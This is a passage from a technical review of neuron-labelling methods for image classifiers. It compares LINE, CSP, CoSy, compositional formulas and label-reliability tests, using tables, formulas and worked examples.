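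The LINE paper compares its method with three earlier ones on 100 units from each of several networks. The AUC in the table measures how well a unit's activation separates generated pictures of its label from unrelated ones. The correlation is between the unit's activations on real images and another vision-language model's estimates of how well the label fits each image.

| Network and training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
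|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97; 0.057 | 0.90; 0.041 | 0.85; 0.047 | 0.77; 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93; 0.051 | 0.89; 0.029 | 0.80; 0.020 | 0.85; 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97; 0.081 | 0.87; 0.033 | 0.88; 0.048 | 0.85; 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94; 0.036 | 0.89; 0.024 | 0.84; 0.016 | 0.84; 0.057 |

*Each cell gives the AUC, then the correlation.*

LINE has the highest AUC throughout, but the test suits it because LINE searches for labels that activate the unit when pictures are generated from them, and the benchmark scores labels on pictures from the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed higher than those of the other methods.

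LINE's lead over Describe-and-Dissect disappears in the correlations, which use no generated pictures. Across these four networks, LINE averages 0.056 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.058. LINE comes first overall only when the average includes two vision transformers, on which a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results. All the correlations are very small. This is partly unavoidable when most images don't contain the concept, but even the best of these labels account for little of how a unit's activation varies over a whole dataset.

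Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited the labelled object out of real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero. The editing sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong.

### Removing what similar pictures share

A unit's strongest images often have more than one thing in common. If most of them show a spider on a web, a method that uses only those images may label the unit "spider" when it responds to the web. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (CSP; Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) also uses similar images that do not activate the unit. The idea comes from an earlier method, FALCON. Its developers found that only about 20 per cent of units met their standard for a clear explanation, and moved on to groups of units. CSP applies the idea to single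 units again.

For each of a unit's 30 strongest images, the program finds the most similar image, according to CLIP, on which the unit's activation is below its own average. Call the CLIP embeddings of the two images $\phi^{+}$ and $\phi^{-}$, both scaled to length 1. The program removes from the first what it shares with the second:

$$v=\phi^{+}-\gamma\,\langle\phi^{+},\phi^{-}\rangle\,\phi^{-}$$

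The setting $\gamma$ lies between 0, which removes nothing, and 1, which removes the shared direction completely. The program adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly, and chooses the label whose text embedding has the largest inner product with the total.

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, one for "spider" and one for "web". A spider on a web is (0.8, 0.6) and a similar spider without a web is (1, 0). Before the subtraction, "spider" scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.6. The inner product of the two embeddings is 0.8, so with $\gamma=1$ the subtraction gives (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), and "web" scores higher. Bouanani and colleagues report a real feature of this kind, which CSP labelled "spider web" and other methods labelled as a spider.

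CSP was tested on 200 channels each from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with each activation map averaged to one number. The candidate labels came from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. A second version of the test added labels that a vision-language model generated from both sets of images for each unit. A label's score is the unit's average activation on generated images of that label, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation on the probing set.

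| Method | ResNet-50, class names | ResNet-50, with suggestions | ResNet-101, class names | ResNet-101, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 38.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 34.1 | 35.3 | 39.8 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.9 |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 34.4 | 41.2 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 31.2 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 41.8 |

CSP extends SemanticLens, which uses only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Linear Explanations fits its labels to the full range of a unit's activations. CSP's advantage is clearer on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-101, where it leads CLIP-Dissect by about a point, with standard errors of around two points. Adding suggestions to the list helped every method, and on these two networks it usually made more difference than switching from CLIP-Dissect to CSP. Linear Explanations did best on a test that correlates activations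 on real images with the label's estimated fit, so CSP's labels may describe a unit's strongest responses better than its ordinary ones.

Subtracting too much can produce a wrong label. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in the same landscape. The subtraction removed most of what elephants have in common with other animals, and CSP with $\gamma=1$ chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$ it chose "African elephant". The same problem occurred on a larger scale with photographs of skin lesions, which look so alike that the two sets of images had an average similarity of 0.96. Full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect, while $\gamma=0.5$ did best once the list included suggestions based on both sets. CSP needs no labels for the probing images, but it depends on the class names that people chose for ImageNet-21k and on the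 text used to train CLIP and the suggesting model.

Like network dissection, all of these methods describe one unit at a time. INVERT can attach several concepts to a unit and LINE keeps a ranked list of them, but both work from the activations of a single channel. CLIP-Dissect uses the other units in the layer, but only to discount words that suit many of them. If a network represented beds by the combined activity of three units, none of which responded reliably to beds on its own, these methods would label each unit separately and might not label any of them "bed".

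## Checking whether a label is correct

CLIP-Dissect gives every unit the best-matching word on its list, even when no word fits well, and other methods can also return a plausible label that is wrong. Suppose a unit fires on dogs. The label "animal" is too broad, because a reader would expect the unit to fire on horses and parrots as well. "Poodle" is too narrow, because the unit also fires on terriers. "Dog lead" is wrong, but it may still fit most of the unit's strongest images if the dogs in them are on leads.

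Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most labelling errors to labels that are too broad or too narrow. For example, "horse" is too narrow for a unit that fires on both horses and dogs, while "bird" is too broad for one that fires only on birds in flight. They also count "dog lead" as too broad for a unit that would not respond to a lead hanging on a hook.

Counting images makes these errors measurable. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 photographs, the unit activates on 200. Dogs appear in 250 photographs, and the unit activates on 160 of those. Animals, including dogs, appear in 1,000, and the unit activates on 180. Poodles appear in 40, and the unit activates on 36.

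A label amounts to a prediction that the unit fires wherever the concept appears. Its precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit, and its recall is the share of images activating the unit that show the concept. Write $n_c$ for the number of images with the concept, $n_a$ for the number that activate the unit and $n_{ac}$ for the number that do both:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{n_{ac}}{n_c},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{n_{ac}}{n_a}$$

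IoU works as before, but here it counts whole images instead of pixels.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 160/250 = 0.64 | 160/200 = 0.80 | 160/290 = 0.55 |
| animal | 180/1,000 = 0.18 | 180/200 = 0.90 | 180/1,020 = 0.18 |
| poodle | 36/40 = 0.90 | 36/200 = 0.18 | 36/204 = 0.18 |

"Animal" has the best recall and "poodle" has the best precision, but "dog" has by far the best IoU. Researchers who think of the unit as a detector of the concept swap the terms "recall" and "precision", so the "precision" in the 2014 survey of scene units is recall in this table.

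The 2017 ratings of network dissection's labels and those of CLIP-Dissect used only a unit's strongest images, so they measured recall but not precision. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism and uses crowd workers to estimate how well a label correlates with a unit's activations on all inputs. This takes more work, since raters in the example would have to look through the 9,800 photographs that don't activate the unit to find the 90 that show dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest showing raters a larger share of the highly activating images and then correcting the score for the uneven sampling.

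Counting can't reveal every labelling error. If every dog in the collection wore a lead and every lead had a dog on it, "dog" and "dog lead" would have identical counts. Researchers would need new pictures showing one without the other to tell which the unit detects.

### Testing labels on generated pictures

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use an image generator to make such pictures. For each label, the generator draws 50 images from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The program runs them through the network, along with a control set of real photographs from the network's validation data, and averages each activation map to one number. It then compares the activations on the two sets with two scores. One is AUC, as in INVERT, which here is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control image.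 The other is the mean activation difference (MAD), the gap between the average for the generated images, $\bar b$, and the average for the control images, $\bar a$, measured in standard deviations of the control activations, $s_a$:

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_a}$$

If a unit's activation averages 0.5 on the control images, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 2.1 on the generated images, the MAD is 4. The AUC reaches its maximum once every generated image activates the unit more than every control image does, but the MAD keeps growing as the unit's response to the generated images gets stronger. A few extreme activations can distort the MAD but hardly affect the AUC.

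Kopf and colleagues first tried this on output units, whose correct labels are the names of the classes. In four ImageNet networks, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for randomly chosen names. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class did. The test was easy because a random class name is rarely close to the correct one, as "animal" would be for a dog unit.

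They then compared three labelling methods on 50 random units from a late layer of each of six networks. They limited INVERT to single concepts.

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61; 0.69 | 0.93; 3.85 | 0.93; 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44; −0.08 | 0.95; 4.98 | 0.96; 4.62 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56; 0.44 | 0.82; 2.52 | 0.85; 2.21 |
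| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65; 1.11 | 0.92; 3.73 | 0.94; 3.54 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer), ImageNet | 0.53; 0.12 | 0.78; 1.29 | 0.89; 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (transformer), ImageNet | 0.59; 0.37 | 0.95; 4.59 | 0.73; 2.70 |

*Each cell gives the average AUC, then the average MAD.*

On the four convolutional networks, INVERT matches or slightly beats CLIP-Dissect on AUC, while CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD. INVERT chooses its labels to maximise an AUC, so its small lead on that score is weak evidence that its labels are better.

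MILAN does not do much better than chance on CoSy, which tests whether the thing described activates the unit. In its developers' own tests, though, its phrases came closest to the wording of human descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues also distrust comparisons with a human description, because many units have no single correct one.

The image generator may be responsible for some of MILAN's low scores, because MILAN's labels included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues concede that generators struggle with abstract labels and with concepts missing from their training data, but add that a good explanation should be understandable. That is a fair reply for "nothing" but less convincing for "white areas", which might accurately describe a unit that responds to white backgrounds.

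This also makes the results for early layers harder to interpret. In a ResNet-18, all the methods' labels scored worse in early layers than in late ones, and those from MILAN and FALCON were close to chance. The early labels may really be worse, since they tend to name whole objects while the units seem to respond to simple patterns. But a correct label for a simple pattern would also be difficult to draw. Kopf and colleagues put FALCON at a further disadvantage by switching off the filter it uses to skip unclear units. With the filter on, it labelled only 27 units in three layers, and its scores were still lower than those of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect.

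CoSy treats all control images as counterexamples, but some may show the concept in the label, and even a perfect image generator would not fix this. Oikarinen and colleagues note that generated pictures therefore work best with scores that such mistakes barely affect. However, labels that are too narrow can also do well on these scores. Suppose a unit fires on all cats and its label is "black cat". The generated black cats activate it strongly. The other cats in the control set should count against the label, but if they make up one control image in 200, the AUC falls only from 1 to about 0.9975.

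### Tampering with the concept labels

A score should fall when a correct label becomes too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues built two tests around this requirement. They first put the scores from 19 earlier studies into a common form. For unit $k$, the list $a_k$ holds its activation on each image, and for a label $t$, the list $c_t$ records whether each image shows the concept, or how likely it is to. Every score is then some measure of similarity between the two lists:

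$$\text{score}=s(a_k,c_t)$$

The studies differ in the measure $s$, the source of the concept labels, whether the lists cover whole images or single pixels, and the choice of images. Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing a label on different images from those used to choose it, because otherwise the label can fit chance features of one collection.

The missing labels test deletes about half of the concept's positive labels at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks random images as showing the concept until the number of positives has roughly doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. In both tests, the score must fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

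Suppose an ideal unit fires on exactly the 100 images out of 10,000 that show its concept. If half of those images lose their labels, the unit still fires on all 50 that count as positive, so recall stays at 1. The AUC used by INVERT and CoSy drops by only 0.0025, as it did for the black cats. If the number of labelled images doubles instead, precision stays at 1. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both tests.

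Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in eight settings, six with image models and two with language models. The table gives the average share of units whose score fell.

| Score | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (ratings of top images) | 99% | 0% | fails |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fails |
| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 53% | 100% | fails |
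| MAD | 60% | 99% | fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails |
| WPMI (MILAN and CLIP-Dissect) | 96% | 59% | borderline |
| IoU (network dissection) | 94% | 100% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |

WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) is the kind of score that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect maximise when choosing a label. F1 combines precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU because it equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The 46 per cent for precision means the score was about as likely to rise as to fall.

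Most failures come from rare concepts. For ideal units that fire on at least a tenth of the images, every score except recall passes the extra labels test. When a concept appears in one image in 1,000, as each ImageNet class does, accuracy hardly changes in either test, because nearly all the images neither show the concept nor activate the unit. Random label changes only roughly imitate real mistakes, so the researchers also replaced some concepts with real broader or narrower categories, and the same scores did well.

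IoU passed, but the test favoured it in the two settings with hidden units. The correct concept for those units was unknown, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the one with the highest IoU. IoU was also less sensitive than correlation on the output units of a scene classifier, where deleting half of the labels lowered IoU for only 57 per cent of units and correlation for 99 per cent.

When a unit's mask is much smaller than the concept, as it often is in network dissection, IoU is far better at detecting labels that are too broad than labels that are too narrow. Suppose a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels, all of them inside a concept that covers 8 per cent. The IoU is 0.5/8, or 0.0625. Deleting half of the concept at random leaves an overlap of 0.25 per cent and a union of 4.25 per cent, so the IoU falls only to 0.059. Doubling the size of the original concept would halve the IoU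 to 0.031.

Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions, mostly output units, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but it is badly affected by constant shifts in activation, which the next layer could easily cancel. In one network, adding 1 to every activation lowered its result from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts each unit's average first.

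CoSy still has some use despite these results. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on the real images that activate a unit most strongly, then combining the two into an F1 score.

### How far a limited set of images can be trusted

A sound score still comes from a limited set of images and may not hold for others. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to bound this error. They define a unit as a function $f$ that gives a number for each image, and a concept as a function $c$ that gives the probability that the image shows it. Labelling the unit means searching a list $C$ for the concept most similar to it on the probing dataset $D$:

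$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in C}\ \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D)$$

The similarity can be IoU, AUC or another score. The hat marks an estimate from $D$, and $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ without it is the true value over the whole population of images. Yan and colleagues describe labelling as roughly the inverse of training a network, because the goal is to find a human concept that matches a fixed function rather than a function that matches fixed human labels. They use this parallel to apply results from learning theory.

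Let $r(\delta)$ be a margin that the error for one concept exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. If each of the $|C|$ concepts gets an equal share of $\delta$, then all the errors together stay within $r(\delta/|C|)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. At worst, the estimate for the chosen concept is too high by this amount and the estimate for the truly best concept, $c^{*}$, is too low by the same amount. Hence

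$$\mathrm{sim}(f,\hat c)\ \ge\ \mathrm{sim}(f,c^{*})-2\,r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

For IoU, the margin is $r(\delta)=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2N}$, where $N$ is the number of images that activate the unit or show the concept. Halving the margin requires four times as many such images.

The guarantee is weak at the scale of network dissection. With 1,197 concepts, $\delta=0.05$ and 500 relevant images, $r$ is about 0.10, so the chosen label's true IoU could be 0.21 below the best available, about five times the 0.04 cut-off for calling a unit a detector. Narrowing the gap to 0.02 would take about 54,000 relevant images, which is most of Broden. Counting pixels instead of images wouldn't help, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. Typical errors are probably much smaller than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

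In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy was the score that needed the fewest images for a reliable estimate, but it fails both tests with altered labels. AUC was much less reliable than IoU for a concept that appears in one image in 1,000.

The theorem assumes a finite list of concepts and probing images drawn independently from the population of interest. Yan and colleagues say that most labelling methods meet these conditions. Broden's list of concepts is finite, but it's harder to say what population its images represent, since they come from five collections made for other purposes. A guarantee for one population doesn't apply to another, so the theorem is compatible with Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that about half of the units they compared got very different labels when probed with ADE20K than with Pascal.

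To measure how stable a unit's label is, Yan and colleagues resample the probing dataset 100 times. Each resample has the original number of images, but some appear more than once and others not at all. They label the unit on every resample, then add the most frequent labels to a set of candidates until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. In their test, resampling added only about 30 per cent to CLIP-Dissect's running time, because the networks process each image just once.

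| Network | Network dissection: share of runs with the top label | CLIP-Dissect: share of runs with the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs (network dissection; CLIP-Dissect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.1; 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.3; 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 7.0; 5.6 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that network dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the location of a unit's response. But on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, network dissection was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect, so location can't be the whole explanation.

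They also derive a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. If the right concept were missing from the set, it could have been chosen in at most five of the 100 runs, which is very unlikely if each run usually chooses it. The bound requires that the right concept be on the list and that its true similarity exceed every other concept's by a fixed margin. A unit that responds to white ellipsoids breaks the first condition if the list offers only "airplane", and a unit with two nearly equal matches comes close to breaking the second.

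The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all sample from the same photographs. If the collection contains very few dogs, resampling it will not add more, and 100 runs can give the same wrong label.

### What the network does with the unit

None of these tests shows whether the network uses a unit as its label suggests, because none of them changes the unit's activation, as ablation does, to see how the prediction responds. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a unit's effect on the output just as important to explain as what the unit detects, and say that leaving it out is perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework.

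Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model that seems to predict pneumonia from a unit for lung opacity, when the unit responds to markings specific to one hospital. Testing the label could expose that mistake. But even if the unit did respond to lung opacity, a doctor would need to know whether changing its activation changed the diagnosis.

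## Units that respond to several concepts

In 2016 Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues described a unit that fires on the wheels of cars, the legs of cows and the paws of cats. Network dissection would give that unit at most one label, and someone who read the label "wheel" would not expect the unit to fire on a cat. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label with a logical formula that can join concepts with OR, require two at once with AND, or exclude one with NOT.

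### Building a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They probed the network with Broden's ADE20K images, which have labels for 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. As in network dissection, a unit's mask covers the top 0.5 per cent of its activations. A formula's mask combines the masks of its concepts. OR keeps the pixels that belong to either concept, AND keeps those that belong to both, and AND NOT removes the second concept's pixels from the first. The formula's score is the IoU of its mask with the unit's.

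For example, the formula for unit 483 is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To see how each step can raise the score, suppose the unit is active on 500 pixels.

| Formula | Pixels it covers | Active pixels among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 3,000 | 200 | 200/3,300 = 0.061 |
| water OR river | 3,500 | 260 | 260/3,740 = 0.070 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 2,000 | 240 | 240/2,260 = 0.106 |

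Adding "river" brings in 60 more active pixels. Excluding "blue" removes 20 active pixels but also 1,480 where the unit was inactive, so the score rises by half.

Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. The program scores every single concept and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of the ten with every concept on the list, using OR, AND and AND NOT in turn. This makes about 33,000 new formulas, and the program again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach the maximum length. INVERT later used a similar search on labels for whole images.

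When only one concept is allowed, unit 106 gets the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with a formula of three concepts and to 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, baseball fields, and courts for volleyball, tennis and badminton, but excludes football fields. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, but the label "bullring" alone would suggest that it detects bullfighting.

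### Related and unrelated concepts

The mean IoU over all 512 units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand, comparing each unit's images with its ten-concept formula. They judged that 88 units (69 per cent) had learned a meaningful combination and that 40 (31 per cent) were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things.

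| Judgement | Units in the sample | Example of the type |
|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance and related names | 50 | towers |
| Similar appearance but unrelated names | 28 | vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a listed concept | 10 | water that is not blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | bookcases and fire stations |

The formula for the vertical-rails unit is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These words have little in common, but the pictures all show upright bars. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only list objects that have them.

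This unit also shows how much the 31 per cent depends on the inspector. If Mu and Andreas hadn't noticed the bars, they would have counted the unit as polysemantic. Some of the 40 may likewise have a common pattern that nobody spotted. The unit for bookcases and fire stations also has garage doors and video shops in its formula, so it might respond to rows of rectangles. Checking this would require testing it on rectangles that belong to none of these things.

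In other cases the single label was misleading or too weak to count. The best single concept for unit 9 is "grass", with an IoU of 0.037, just below network dissection's cut-off. Its best formula of three concepts is "ball pit OR plaything OR kindergarten classroom", which doesn't include grass. Mu and Andreas classed this unit as polysemantic.

Formulas can also separate units to which network dissection gives the same label. Fifteen units have "pool table" as their best single concept. When three concepts are allowed, the formulas for two of these units also include arcade and slot machines, and those for another two include golf courses and fairways. Across the layer, 42 per cent of the single-concept labels are unique, compared with 97 per cent of the three-concept formulas. Mu and Andreas see this increase as evidence that units are more specialised than their single labels suggest.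 It is weaker evidence than the pool table examples, because formulas long enough to fit chance patterns in each unit's activations would also all be different.

### Why longer formulas score higher

A ten-concept formula can't score lower than the best single concept if the search is free to stop early. The rise in IoU therefore needs a closer look. How little a new concept has to contribute follows from the definition of IoU. Let $I$ be the number of pixels in the overlap and $U$ the number in the union. Suppose OR adds a region with $g$ active pixels and $e$ inactive ones. The active pixels were already in the union, so only the inactive ones enlarge it, and the score rises when

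$$\frac{I+g}{U+e}>\frac{I}{U}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{g}{e}>\mathrm{IoU}$$

If the IoU is 0.05, adding a region raises it if more than one in 21 of the region's pixels is active, regardless of what the other pixels show. The condition is reversed for AND NOT, where removing a region raises the IoU if the region's ratio of active to inactive pixels is below the current IoU.

A unit is active on 0.5 per cent of positions, so one in 21 is still about ten times the average rate, and a common concept unrelated to the unit would not enter the formula. A rare concept might, because some scenes appear in only ten or so photographs and a unit may happen to fire in a few of them. With 33,000 candidates at each step, the search is likely to find some of these coincidences. It also picks the formula that scores highest on the probing images and reports its score on those same images, so part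 of the gain might disappear on new photographs.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, compared three-concept formulas with single labels. With the formulas, mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but the average share of a unit's most active area that lay on the labelled concepts rose only from 14 to 15 per cent. IoU improved mainly because the formulas' masks were a better size and contained less area where the unit was inactive.

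A higher-scoring formula can also be a less useful description. The best single concept for unit 32 is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. The three-concept formula "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring" scores 0.058, but Mu and Andreas describe the unit as responding to red things, as the single-concept label suggests. A list of red places can score higher than "red" because IoU for colours has a low ceiling.

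### From the formula to the prediction

Mu and Andreas also asked whether how well a formula fit its unit was related to the network's accuracy. For each unit, they measured accuracy on the images where it was active. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.31 with the IoU of the unit's formula, so IoU accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The units may not cause the higher accuracy, because a scene with a distinctive object, such as a pool table, could be easy both to classify and to match with a concept. In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The concepts there were mostly single words, and a unit that matched them well tended to reflect a crude shortcut, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction.

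In a more direct test, Mu and Andreas used the formulas to plan changes to a picture. The weights connecting the layer to the class scores determine how much each unit contributes to each class. One of the largest contributors to "clean room" was a unit whose formula included ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This worked fairly reliably unless the igloo was very small. Pasting a cradle into a street scene to produce "fire escape" was less reliable.

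In another case, a unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto". Other networks trained on Places365 also misclassified the edited picture. Those networks do not contain this unit, so the mistake probably comes from the training photographs, in which swimming holes may rarely have blue water. The other networks did not misclassify the igloo example in the same way, so it is better evidence about one network's units.

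Someone who knew only the class names would be unlikely to guess that pasting in an igloo would make the network predict "clean room". But Mu and Andreas chose their examples and give no overall success rate. A pasted igloo also changes the activations of many units, so to show that this unit was responsible, they would have had to repeat the test with the unit switched off. They warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

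### The other activations

All these formulas describe the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues object that the rest of the network also receives the weaker activations, and that a unit could respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, sorts a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges using K-means, which groups nearby values. For each range, it makes a mask of the positions whose activations fall within that range and searches for the formula of up to three concepts that best matches the mask.

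One search took over an hour, so running five per unit would have been slow. La Rosa and colleagues reduced the time per search to under two minutes by estimating the highest IoU each candidate could have and calculating exact scores only for the promising ones. The average number of exact calculations per unit fell from about 40,000 to 129, and the search still finds the best formula beam search could reach.

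The method was applied to the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. In the table, a "default" formula is one that the search also returns for untrained networks, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Active area the formula covers | Units with a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
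| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

The lowest range has the highest IoU and the least informative formulas. Weak activations cover large areas, and so do colours, so the two overlap a lot even if the unit has learned nothing about colour. Comparing the IoU of different ranges is therefore misleading. Default formulas seem to occur with activations near zero rather than with low activations in general. In a DenseNet layer whose activations can be negative, values near zero fall in the middle range, and 95 per cent of the formulas for that range were defaults.

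Above the lowest ranges, many units become more specific as the activation rises. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets throughout these ranges, but in increasingly narrow settings. Moderate activations often lie around an object and the strongest ones on it. Unit 368 instead responds to a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and called a unit polysemantic unless the labels for all its ranges were related. They judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic, but caution that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas found 31 per cent among the strongest activations. Some of the difference must come from the stricter standard, since five formulas give an unrelated concept more chances to appear than one does.

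Weaker activations also affect the output. Masking the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent of the network's predictions, and masking any one of the upper four ranges changed between 11.6 and 13.8 per cent. Masking the lowest range, where most formulas are defaults, still changed 9.7 per cent. This supports the objection, although the top 0.5 per cent presumably contains far fewer activations than the lower ranges, so each of the strongest activations probably has a larger effect.

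The formulas may change with activation strength because different strengths stand for different concepts, or because a larger mask favours colours over objects, as it does in network dissection. La Rosa and colleagues doubt that size explains their results, because colours and objects have similar average areas in their data but respond in opposite ways to a looser threshold. However, IoU depends on the total area over all images, which must be far greater for colours because most objects appear in few photographs. Their stronger argument is that when they took equal shares of the highest and lowest activations, the two sets of formulas contained different kinds of concept.

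### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to candidates it has discarded. If the best combination starts with a concept that ranks eleventh by itself, the program may discard that concept at the first step. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026; first released November 2025) describe a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, so that they could check how often beam search misses it.

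Nearly 1,200 concepts allow about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. The program avoids scoring most of them by working out limits on their IoU. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels. "Dog" covers 40 of these and 60 others, and "white" covers 30 of them and 100 others. Without comparing the two masks, one can tell that "dog OR white" covers at most 40 + 30 = 70 active pixels and at least 100 inactive ones. Its IoU is therefore at most

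$$\frac{70}{100+100}=0.35$$

The program can discard this formula if another has already reached 0.40 and no more concepts can be added to this one. For formulas that can take more concepts, it also estimates the most those concepts could add. Pixels with only one label make the limits tighter, because two concepts can't both cover them. The search ends when no remaining formula could beat the best one found.

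With Broden's overlapping labels and three-concept formulas, beam search returned a different formula for 9 per cent of the units in a ResNet-18, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet-161. In their conference slides, La Rosa and Gilpin also report 26 per cent for EfficientViT, a newer design.

The loss in IoU was small. Among the ResNet units with different formulas, mean IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077, and the gains in the other two networks were no larger. The search is therefore not the main cause of low scores for compositional explanations. The wording of the explanations could still change a good deal, because most of the differing formulas contained different concepts.

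Formulas with equal scores can suggest different things about a unit. For one unit, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the dataset can't test this. The new search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels without suggesting that.

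The guarantee applies only to formulas that add one new concept at a time, and "optimal" refers to IoU on one set of images. The optimal search takes about an hour and a half per unit on Broden, compared with two minutes for the faster versions of beam search. The optimal search is slowest for units that match nothing well, and La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using beam search for those.

### Masks for words the user chooses

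A search can find a concept such as "vertical rails" only if the concept has masks. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user write the list of concepts. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which links regions of an image to written descriptions, then produces the masks. They mainly used CAT-Seg, which can mark categories that were not in its training data, unlike the segmentation network in the 2020 version of network dissection.

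On a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, formulas from the segmentation model's masks fitted about as well as those from human masks. For the highest activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. But each score uses the method's own masks, so a consistent mistake by the segmentation model would not necessarily lower it. The two methods shared only 56 per cent of their concepts for these activations. Some differences are harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player", which probably label the same object. Others are errors, as when the model marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

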